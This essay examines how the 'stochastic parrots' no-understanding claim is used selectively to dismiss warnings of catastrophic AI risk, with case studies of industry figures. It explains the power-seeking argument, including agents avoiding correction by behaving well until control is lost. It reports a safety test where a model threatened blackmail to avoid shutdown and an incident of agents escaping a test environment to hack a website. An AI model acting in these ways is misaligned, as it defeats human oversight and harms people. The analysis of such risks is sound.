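# Selective use of the "stochastic parrots" claim to dismiss catastrophic AI risk

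## What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed and what the argument for catastrophic risk claims

In a 2021 paper, four researchers described a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a "stochastic parrot." "Stochastic" means random according to some distribution of probabilities, and to parrot is to repeat without understanding. The phrase has come to stand for the broader claim that language models do not understand the language they process or produce (the no-understanding claim). Critics of the AI industry use this claim to argue that its products are unreliable and oversold. Other people reason that a program without understanding does not plan a takeover, and they use the claim to answer warnings about catastrophic risk, the risk of AI causing harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

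Some people who build or fund AI rely on the claim that language models lack understanding to counter warnings of catastrophic risk, but reject it when it counts against a product. To judge this selective use, readers need to know what the researchers behind the phrase "stochastic parrots" argued and what the warnings assume. The two arguments came from different people and, in their original form, hardly overlap.

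### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Every language model starts from the task of estimating how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Researchers call this piece a token, and it may be a character, a word or part of a word. The idea goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon in the late 1940s. For decades engineers implemented it with n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting how often each candidate followed the previous few words in a large body of text.

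Current models replace the counting with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Emily Bender, the University of Washington linguist who coined the parrot phrase, described the training cycle in the lecture *ChatGP-why* (2023). The network takes in a sequence of words and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The training program compares this output with the word that actually came next and slightly adjusts the parameters. The network computes P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), and training lowers the penalty −ln P for the word that did occur. For example, if a text reads "The kettle is empty" and the network, given the first three words, assigns "empty" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. To write new text, the program picks a probable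 next word, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text.

Up to this point the system only continues text. Further training and tool use can turn it into an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, data workers or users evaluate the model's outputs, and developers use the evaluations to adjust the parameters again. Bender described this step in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as part of the human labour behind AI products. Developers also score outputs automatically where a result is easy to check, for example by running code against its tests. After such training the model still emits one token at a time, but the probabilities reflect what earned a high score as well as what a human writer would probably put next.

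To let a model use tools, developers run it inside an ordinary program that scans its output for commands in an agreed format, such as a web search or an instruction to run some code. The program executes each command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The model still produces only text, but the program can act on that text to move files, place orders and send messages.

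### The octopus and the limits of form

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made the theoretical case for the no-understanding claim in their 2020 paper *Climbing Towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They start from definitions, which Bender restated in the 2023 lecture. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, then meaning is a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, each joining an expression to what a speaker wants to convey with it. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, joins expressions to their standing meanings (S), which don't depend on the speaker. Understanding an expression in a context means recovering the intent behind it.

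A model trained only on text receives linguistic expressions but not the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between the two, and concluded that such a model cannot learn meaning from any amount of text because that relation is not in the data.

They illustrated the point with a story about an octopus, which Weil retold in *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), a magazine profile of Bender. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies very accurately. O then starts answering A in B's place, and A doesn't notice at first. One day A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it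 off with sticks. O cannot help because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

The lecture also included an easier test. A announces a new invention, a coconut catapult, and O can pass by replying "Cool idea! Great job!" because A, as an active listener, gives the reply its meaning. For the bear test, Bender took O's answers, including "The bear is chasing me!", from a demonstration of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

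Present-day chatbots give usable advice about bears and sticks, so the octopus's failure in that demonstration is a poor guide to what language models can do. The underlying argument does not depend on the demonstration, because its conclusion follows from the definitions. A system could give good answers and still lack the relation M in Bender and Koller's sense. In a 2023 update, Bender leaves out performance and asks whether a visitor who knows no Thai could learn it in the National Library of Thailand, given unlimited time but no one to talk to and no pictures or foreign-language text on the shelves. The strategies that work, such as finding the translation of a book the visitor already knows well, all bring in information from outside.

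Christopher Manning, a Stanford computational linguist and a partner in an AI venture fund, told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a "narrow position". He favours defining a word's meaning as a description of the contexts in which it appears. On that definition, text contains meaning and a model can extract it. The dispute is therefore partly over the words "meaning" and "understand", which cover several different abilities.

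Bender and Koller's argument covers systems that encounter only linguistic form, and it is open to dispute whether images, human ratings and the results of tool calls supply the missing connection to the world. Bender maintained in 2026 that the models behind current chatbots are at a fundamental level still "only manipulating linguistic form".

### What the 2021 paper concluded

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, while Switch-C, which Google researchers presented in 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. Timnit Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Google approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names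 off. Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020. Mitchell, who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost hers two months later.

In a passage on why people find machine text coherent, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper supports this with Bender and Koller's octopus argument about linguistic form and with experimental evidence. Models had scored well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, as researchers showed by altering the test data to remove the cues. The paper also says that no communicative intent or model of the world lies behind the text. The claim that there is no world model goes beyond the octopus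 argument, and evidence about a network's inner workings can bear on it.

Much of the paper concerns harms that would arise whether or not models understand anything. It cites an estimate that one experiment in designing and training a large network emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. It cites another estimate that raising a standard translation-quality score by 0.1 cost about $150,000 in computing. It also points out that the people most exposed to climate change seldom speak the languages that the big models serve.

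Language models acquire bias from their training data. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. One widely used filter discards any page containing one of about 400 mostly sexual words. This removes pornography, but also pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another. Models trained on such data repeat its stereotypes, and their output may end up in the training data of the next model.

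"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that people trust language models' output too much because the models do not understand what they produce. People interpret language by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and they do this by reflex even when no speaker exists, so they give fluent text more credit than it deserves. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. It also warns that extremists could fill recruitment forums with generated posts from invented sympathisers, and that text could enter public conversation with nobody accountable for its truth.

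"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" treats language models' lack of understanding as a source of danger. Any argument from that lack of understanding to a conclusion about quality or danger needs a linking premise. Here the premise is roughly that if a system produces text without meaning anything by it, and readers take the text as meant, they will trust it where they should not. The paper warns that systems that convincingly imitate people "bring risk of extreme harms". It urges researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs before building, collect only as much data as they can document, and look for methods that do not need ever larger models.

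Bender has since objected to how other people have used the phrase. She explained her own use of it in an October 2024 interview, which Bender, Costello and colleagues published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025). She meant the metaphor to make vivid that a model generating text handles only the form of language. She said it is better understood as coming from the verb "to parrot" than from the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. People deeply invested in AI heard the phrase as an insult to something they identified with, and others went on to use it as an insult against human beings, which Bender considers dehumanising. She said it is "just a description" when applied to a language model. By the same reasoning, the phrase describes what language models do and is not a critique of them. The paper's criticism is of the people who build ever larger models and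 put their output before the public.

### How a capable agent could come to seek power

Some warnings of AI catastrophe are about people who misuse AI, but people most often use the parrot claim against warnings about AI agents. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the core of the argument about agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

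The argument for catastrophic risk begins with a goal that is slightly wrong. Developers can rarely specify everything they want, so they reward something measurable that usually accompanies it. For example, an agent might get a higher score when customer complaints fall. Fixing the product raises the score, but so does making the complaint form hard to find. Training based only on the score does not distinguish between the two.

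The argument then turns to means. Money, computing power, access to accounts and influence over people help with almost any goal. Let A be the set of outcomes that an agent can bring about now, and A′ the larger set that it could bring about with more resources. Let u measure how well an outcome meets the agent's goal. Since A′ includes everything in A, the best outcome in A′ is at least as good as the best in A:

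max u over A′ ≥ max u over A

This holds whatever u is, so an agent that is good at finding effective plans will tend, other things being equal, towards plans that gain resources, even if its goal is only to reduce complaints. Researchers call this power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal.

Human correction limits what the agent can bring about. If people switch it off or retrain it, it can no longer achieve its current goal. Plans that avoid correction, or that involve behaving well until correction is no longer possible, therefore score better against that goal. If such an agent is more capable than the people trying to stop it, they could lose control of it permanently.

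The inequality holds, but it is weaker than the conclusion. It leaves out the downsides of gaining resources, and it assumes that a trained system pursues some goal consistently enough for u to describe it. Critics can contest both points without relying on the "stochastic parrots" claim. The argument doesn't mention meaning, consciousness or malice, but it does require an agent that can find workable plans in unfamiliar situations. If that ability depends on some kind of understanding, the claim that language models lack understanding becomes relevant.

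Public warnings rarely explain any of this. Goudarzi (2023) reported that in May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction, so signing it does not show that someone accepts the power-seeking argument in particular.

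### Where the two arguments met

Omohundro's paper was thirteen years old when the "stochastic parrots" paper appeared, so Bender and her co-authors could have addressed the power-seeking argument. Their discussion of risks does not mention goal-directed agents or loss of human control. The closest it comes to organised violence is the example of a human recruiter for extremist causes using a text generator.

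The technology of the time partly explains this. Bender recalled in the 2024 interview that in late 2020 people mostly used language models as components of larger systems, for instance to pick the most likely of several transcripts produced by a speech recogniser. The authors felt they were on "thin ice" writing about generated text at all. In the 2023 lecture, Bender called the paper's contents warnings rather than predictions and listed what its authors had missed, including the shift to treating language models as "everything machines".

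Anyone who uses the paper against the power-seeking argument must therefore assume that a system that does not understand language cannot carry out dangerous plans. The paper does not make this claim, which may be true but needs its own defence.

The two arguments met in public in March 2023, when people warning of catastrophe cited the paper. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter, which Daily Nous reproduced in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), described a race to build "powerful digital minds" that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Its references included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

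The four authors objected to the letter in a joint statement, which Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, summarized the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* as saying that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

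These objections concern priorities and responsibility, and they could hold even if the power-seeking argument were sound. Bender has also given a reason that bears more directly on agents. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced lines for a *New York Times* reporter about hacking any system on the internet. Bender told Weil that people could respond as if the chatbot contained an agent with ill will, which she called the "Terminator fantasy", or they could notice that the technology encourages them to imagine such an agent. The second response suits a chatbot whose output only appears on a screen. It is less clearly adequate when another program executes the output as commands, because the commands take effect whether or not anyone imagines a mind behind them.

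Bender and her co-authors, however, apply the claim that language models lack understanding consistently. They use it to dispute the industry's account of its products, and they reject talk of powerful digital minds as more of the same hype.

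## Who has rejected the claim for products and used it against warnings

Selective adoption means rejecting the claim that language models lack understanding when it counts against a product, but relying on it when it counts against a warning. Unlike Bender, people who sell language models or invest in them stand to gain from this.

To show that someone has used the claim selectively, a critic needs two statements from the same speaker. In one, the speaker credits a product with understanding or dismisses the idea that it has none. In the other, the speaker tells people not to fear AI because it does not understand. An executive who promises only that a chatbot will save its users an hour a day has said nothing about whether it understands, and so has not rejected the claim.

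A person can use the claim against products, warnings of catastrophe, both or neither. Bender uses it against both. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, uses it against neither. In an October 2023 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he granted that language models only predict the next word, but said they have to understand the sentences to do this well. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%, though he calls such estimates a "wild guess".

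Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, uses the claim only to criticize products. In the essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he wrote that language models are unreliable and have little to do with superintelligence, but that a system need not be superintelligent to cause serious problems. He worried about very widespread use of unreliable AI, and thought terrorism aided by language models could lead to nuclear war or the release of a dangerous pathogen.

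| | Uses the claim against warnings of catastrophe | Does not use it against warnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the claim against products** | Emily Bender | Gary Marcus |
| **Rejects the claim for products** | The selective position | Geoffrey Hinton |

Whether the selective position is consistent is a separate matter from whether anyone holds it.

### A test for a true case

The AI industry has thousands of spokespeople, so it is easy to find two who contradict each other. A case counts as selective adoption of the claim only if it meets stricter conditions, each of which rules out an innocent explanation.

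Both statements must come from the same speaker. If one executive says that a model understands and another says that it does not, they disagree, but neither has been selective. An organisation can count as the speaker when both people speak on its behalf, but this is weaker evidence because they may never have discussed the question.

The statements must also be about the same systems and date from the same period. Someone can reasonably think that this year's model understands a legal contract and that a model from 2019 did not. People change their minds too, and in a field that moves this fast they often should. Statements made a few months apart are acceptable, but ones made several years apart are weak evidence of selective use.

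Finally, a case counts only if the speaker's argument against the risk depends on the claim that the model doesn't understand. The test is whether the conclusion still has support once that claim is removed. For example, an executive might tell customers that an assistant understands their contracts and, in the same month, tell legislators that it could never escape human control because it only guesses the next word. This case counts because, without the remark about guessing words, the legislators have no reason left to feel safe. It would not count if the executive had said that the assistant could not escape because it runs on a sealed computer, since that argument does not depend on understanding.

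### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*. The firm's introduction to a follow-up conversation, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), describes it as a nearly 7,000-word article meant to dispel fears about AI, "both real and imagined". Shin (2023) reported from a podcast interview that Andreessen wrote it because he thought the world had become hysterical about AI.

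Near the start of the essay, Andreessen defines AI as the use of mathematics and software to teach computers to "understand, synthesize, and generate knowledge" in ways similar to how people do it. He promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable". His description changes when he turns to the fear that AI will kill everyone. He writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" and will not try to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

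Both descriptions appear in one essay and are about AI in general, so the speaker, the date and the systems are the same. It is doubtful, though, that Andreessen's argument against the warning depends on the claim that AI does not understand. He argues that AI is not alive and wants nothing, and he does not say that it fails to understand. A person can believe that a machine understands a question perfectly well and still has no wishes about the answer.

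On a broader reading, Andreessen does qualify. He also calls it superstitious to think that AI will develop "a mind of its own". If only a mind can understand, then denying AI a mind also denies it the understanding he credited it with earlier. His AI tutor makes this reading more tempting, because he promises that the software will be compassionate, and compassion is normally a trait of living things. He must mean that the tutor will behave compassionately, whatever it feels. He does not explain why a machine could not have goals in the same behavioural sense, which is the only sense the power-seeking argument requires.

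Andreessen also complains that the people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. That objection does not depend on whether AI understands anything. In October 2023, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he again described AI generously, writing that its developers are "literally making sand think". His record therefore comes very close to selective adoption, but when he dismisses the risk, he denies that AI is alive or has desires. It counts as a case only for readers who take "does not understand" to cover life and desire as well.

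### Meta and Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta released the language model Llama 2 and let most businesses use it for free. Once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone can run and alter it, and critics argued that this would help people with bad intentions. OpenAI had once shared its models openly too, but by then its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had called that policy wrong.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of Britain, answered these worries on BBC radio the day after the release (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'*). Clegg said that many warnings of existential threats concern models "that don't currently exist", autonomous ones that could think for themselves. He said the models Meta was releasing fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid". He compared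 them to "great gigantic auto-fill tools" that try to guess the next word, and said they have "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

This is very nearly the description that Bender and her co-authors gave in 2021, and Clegg's argument depends on it. His only stated reason for thinking that Llama 2 was nothing like the systems in the warnings was that it just guesses words.

Meta's researchers described the same model differently in *Llama 2* (2023), the technical paper released with it. Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained the models on 2 trillion tokens, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The chat versions beat other openly available chat models on most of the researchers' tests. Based on human ratings of helpfulness and safety, the researchers thought these versions might be "a suitable substitute for closed-source models", meaning commercial products such as ChatGPT. They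 also asked the chat model to use tools, including a search engine and a calculator. They wrote that it was "able to understand" what the tools were for and what inputs they needed "just through the semantics", although nobody had trained it to use tools.

When discussing risk, Meta's spokesman described Llama 2 as a machine that guesses words. Within about a day of that statement, before or after, Meta's researchers described the product as picking up what a tool is for from the semantics, or meaning, of the tool's description.

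Several things soften the contrast. Clegg never said that the model understands. His one boast in the interview was that Meta's models were "safer" than any others that companies had released openly, which is not a claim about intelligence. Calling the product "quite stupid" is also an odd way to sell it, and a customer listening to the BBC that morning would have learned of its limits. The researchers did not oversell Llama 2 either. They reported a large gap between it and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and they may have used "understand" as loosely as engineers often do.

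Clegg also limited his argument to models that existed in 2023. He did not say that a system built on next-word prediction could never become dangerous, so he could call a later, more capable model dangerous without contradicting himself.

Meta meets the test, but Clegg as an individual does not, because he accounts for only half of the pattern. He was speaking for the company about the release of Llama 2, and the paper was the company's account of the model. A business that read the paper and a listener who heard the interview would have formed different ideas of what Llama 2 was, and each idea suited Meta's purpose for that audience.

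### Huang's "0% chance"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has become the most prominent opponent of warnings about AI catastrophe. In September 2026 he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He seems an obvious candidate for the selective position because Nvidia's chips run much of the AI industry, but whether he holds it depends on his reasons for dismissing the warnings.

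In the CBS interview, Huang said that the industry's dire warnings were not based on science and that the people who issued them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reported that he regarded safety as mainly a job for engineers and wanted governments to hold companies to existing laws before writing new ones. A few days later he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science" and that the track record of the people who predict doom was "horrible", according to Scribner. His favourite example is Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists. Huang says that software did become better than people at reading scans, yet the number of radiologists grew.

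These reasons do not justify Huang's figure of 0%. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that calling a prediction unscientific is a claim about evidence, not probability. Huang has a fair point that nobody can calculate Hinton's 10%, and Hinton agrees. But if nobody has the evidence for 10%, nobody has it for 0% either. Huang had sounded less certain in December 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan*, 2025). The two remarks are compatible, since the 0% is about a single year and the Rogan remark is about the long run. None of Huang's reasons is the no-understanding claim.

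Huang says plainly that AI understands. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, he defines intelligence as including "perception and understanding and reasoning" together with planning, and calls it "a functional thing". He expects AI to recognise and understand human anxiety, but doubts that a chip will ever feel nervous. He told Rogan much the same, saying he believed "completely" that people can build a machine that understands information and instructions, breaks problems down and solves them, according to the transcript Zuhair published in *“An AI Doomsday Is Never Going to Happen”, Says NVIDIA's Jensen Huang*. In the same answer, he called a loss of human control "extremely unlikely".

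He has come closer to the parrot claim when discussing particular incidents. Rogan asked him about a safety test in which Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Huang replied that the model "probably read somewhere" about people doing such things, according to Rude Vulture's *Nvidia CEO debunks fear that AI will become sentient*, and Zuhair reports that he suggested a novel as the source. This is a parrot explanation, in which the model produced a threat because threats follow such situations in its training text. Huang had credited AI with understanding in the same conversation, so he both rejected the parrot claim and used it against a warning.

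But Huang offered the explanation as evidence that the model was not conscious, and did not use it to argue that such a model is harmless. He argued for safety on other grounds, telling Rogan that developers will spend much of AI's growing power on making it more accurate and better behaved, and that defenders will share what they learn, as computer security experts already do.

Huang does use a limit on understanding to calm people down in his remarks about "god AI", but the limit is one of degree. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reported that he said on the podcast No Priors that he did not see any researchers with a reasonable ability to create such a thing. He described it as a system that understands human language, genomes, proteins, molecules and physics "all supremely well", according to Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful”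 To The Industry*. An AI that understands some of these subjects well and others poorly still has understanding, which is consistent with his other remarks about the technology.

In 2026 Huang mostly argued from the nature of software. In July he said that people should treat AI agents as tools, not humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*). In the Klein interview, according to a Chinese report, he described AI as software and algorithms that have no "will" of their own and pursue an objective people have given them (董, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*). This resembles Andreessen's argument, except that Andreessen says AI has no goals, while Huang says it has the goals people give it.

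Huang's response to real incidents shows the difference. Much of the Klein interview concerned OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Huang took the incident at face value, whereas someone who relied on the no-understanding claim might have said that a text predictor cannot really go rogue. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he saw two engineering problems: the testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had specified which ways of reaching the objective were off limits. He said that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

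The second of those problems is the starting point of the power-seeking argument. Huang accepts that it is real and thinks engineers can solve it. According to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, Nvidia introduced a product based on that view at the end of September, software that confines agents and monitors them from outside, and a company vice president said the software could have stopped the Hugging Face breach.

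Huang therefore does not count as a case of selective adoption. He rejects the no-understanding claim for products and, on the whole, does not use it against warnings. He agrees with Hinton about what the machines can do but disagrees about whether people can keep them under control. His "0%" does deserve criticism as overconfident.

### LeCun, Altman and Google

Three other names come up in discussions of the stochastic parrot claim. Each has a record that resembles the selective position from a distance.

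Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company released Llama 2. In 2023 he called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He has also argued for years, even as Meta spent heavily on language models, that they will not lead to human-level intelligence. He says they do not understand the physical world, have no lasting memory, and cannot really reason or plan. LeCun therefore uses the claim against both products and warnings, which puts him in the same category as Bender, although they agree on little else.

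While at Meta, LeCun did promote its products. In November 2022 he promoted Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and defended it after critics showed that it invented facts and references. Meta took the public demonstration down after three days. LeCun said the model helped people write papers as driver assistance helps people drive. A driver who uses lane-keeping still has to watch the road, so the comparison implies that the model does not know what it is writing about. When Llama 2 came out, he said that it would change the market for language models, which it could do without understanding anything.

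LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works and to plan by predicting the results of their actions. He now has a financial stake in the limits of language models as well as a scientific opinion. Because he wants to build machines that understand and plan, he cannot call them safe on the ground that they lack understanding. He argues instead that engineers can give them fixed objectives and guardrails that the machines cannot override. His case for the safety of future AI is therefore about design, much like Huang's. His case for present systems still rests partly on the claim that language models cannot plan, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face make that claim harder to defend than it was in 2023.

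The best-known rejection of the parrot phrase came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In December 2022, days after his company released ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke can mean that models understand as people do, or that people are less special than they think. Either way, Altman was rejecting the use of the phrase to belittle language models. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature". Together, the two remarks look like selective adoption, since Altman playfully equated people with machines when critics attacked the product but called it a mere tool when politicians worried about it.

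The comparison fails because Altman's Senate remark answered a question about jobs and did not dismiss catastrophic risk. His point was that people control how they use GPT-4 and that it does tasks, not whole jobs. At the same hearing he said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. He had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the United Nations about the risks of AI in September 2026. People have accused Altman of many inconsistencies, but he has not made a habit of using the parrot claim to dismiss the danger, so he belongs nearer to Hinton in the table.

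Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, set out the company's objections to the 2021 paper in a letter to staff. He wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research. It discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning newer, more efficient ones, and raised the problem of bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it. These objections are unrelated to whether language models understand, so they do not show that Google rejected the claim.

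Google has said that its language models understand language when announcing products, but described them as imitating text when rejecting a claim that one was sentient. In May 2021 it introduced a model for its search engine called MUM and wrote that it "not only understands language, but also generates it". A year later Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. A Google spokesman replied that the evidence did not support this, and added that such systems "imitate the types of exchanges found in millions of sentences".

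Google did the same thing in a different dispute. Lemoine thought that LaMDA had feelings and deserved consideration, not that it would seize power, and Google's answer was about feelings. A company can believe, as Huang does, that its software understands a search query and feels nothing. The two statements were also about different models and came a year apart. Google's record shows how readily a company uses the parrot description when it needs one, but includes no case of Google using it against a warning of catastrophe.

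### How many cases survive

Only one of the six records meets every condition, and it concerns a company, Meta. In July 2023, Meta told developers that Llama 2 could understand what a tool was for, and told the public that the model was no threat because it guesses the next word. Different people made these two statements. No individual among the six clearly holds the selective position. Andreessen comes closest, and whether he counts as a second case depends on whether "does not understand" includes having no life, mind or wishes.

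## The different things "does not understand" can mean

Whether Andreessen is a case of selective adoption depends on what "does not understand" means. People use the phrase for at least six claims: that a model only reproduces word statistics, that it cannot reason reliably in new situations, that its words have no connection to the world, that it cannot answer for what it says, that it has no goals, and that it has no experience. Researchers can test some of these claims and have found strong evidence against a few. Others depend on definitions or have no known test.

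### One phrase, several claims

*The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) objects to treating understanding as a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. In its example, someone carrying a heavy load walks up to a door, looks at a bystander and calls out "door!" The bystander may be able to use the word correctly in sentences (structural understanding), point to the door (referential understanding), work out that the person wants help (social understanding) and open the door (performative understanding). A bystander who replies "yes, it is" knows the word and what it refers to, but misses the request.

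Sahlgren and Carlsson mainly criticized Bender and Koller's definition of understanding as recovering the speaker's intent. They pointed out that, under this definition, a scripted program that phones restaurants and sorts the replies into a few fixed intents would understand language more fully than a model that nearly matches people at reading comprehension. Bender and Koller could answer that an entry in a program's list is not an intent in their sense. Even so, the example shows that it makes little sense to rank such different systems on a single scale.

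It does not show that using words correctly is enough for every purpose. Sahlgren and Carlsson themselves acknowledged that a language model alone could never carry out an instruction in the world. Developers have since given models tools, so this limit no longer applies to tasks a computer can do.

David Manheim, an AI researcher, separated the claims further in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He listed seven claims that share the "stochastic parrot" label and gave a verdict on each. He had earlier complained that people repeat the phrase often "without any mental process behind it", as *Here’s An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* reported.

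| Manheim's name for it | The claim | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models only follow fixed odds for which token comes after which | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is the wrong kind for reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot really update their beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no genuine goals | Ill |
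| Social normative | They cannot be accountable or fill a social role | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some ingredient that no computation supplies, such as consciousness | Unkillable |

Manheim calls the people who describe models as stochastic parrots a "conflationary alliance", Andrew Critch's term for a group whose members use the same word but mean different things by it. One critic thinks that models are simple, another wants somebody to be accountable for their output, and a third denies that they have goals. These critics would recommend different policies and change their minds on different evidence. When evidence refutes one version of the claim, a critic can switch to another without admitting it, though Manheim does not think that critics necessarily do this on purpose.

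He was writing about critics of language models, but the ambiguity is just as convenient for someone who uses the phrase to dismiss a warning. Whether switching between senses can make the selective position consistent is a separate question.

A reader commented under the post that Manheim had left out grounding, the connection between words and the things in the world they refer to. This is a serious omission, since grounding is what Bender and Koller's octopus lacks. The six claims discussed here include grounding, merge Manheim's two claims about reasoning, and omit the "frozen" claim, which rests on a model's parameters normally staying fixed after training. Models can still use new information in the text they receive and can store notes for later, so Manheim now considers this an engineering limit.

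### It only reproduces word statistics

According to this claim, a model's output depends only on how often words followed one another in its training text, as in old n-gram models. Such a system could repeat a sum it had seen but could not work out a new one.

One version of the claim is true but trivial. A language model computes the probabilities for the next token from a limited stretch of preceding text, so mathematically it is a Markov chain whose states are all the possible stretches. The claim is substantive only if it is about how the model computes those probabilities, and it can't do so only by counting which tokens followed each stretch in its training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token sequences, while Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 × 10¹² tokens. Most long passages that a model receives are new, so it needs some way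 of treating different passages alike.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a model's network to find out how it works. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), reviews their findings and concludes that the picture of models as mere imitators of word patterns is "increasingly untenable".

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. A move in Othello flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers left every game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data, and the model still produced legal moves in them.

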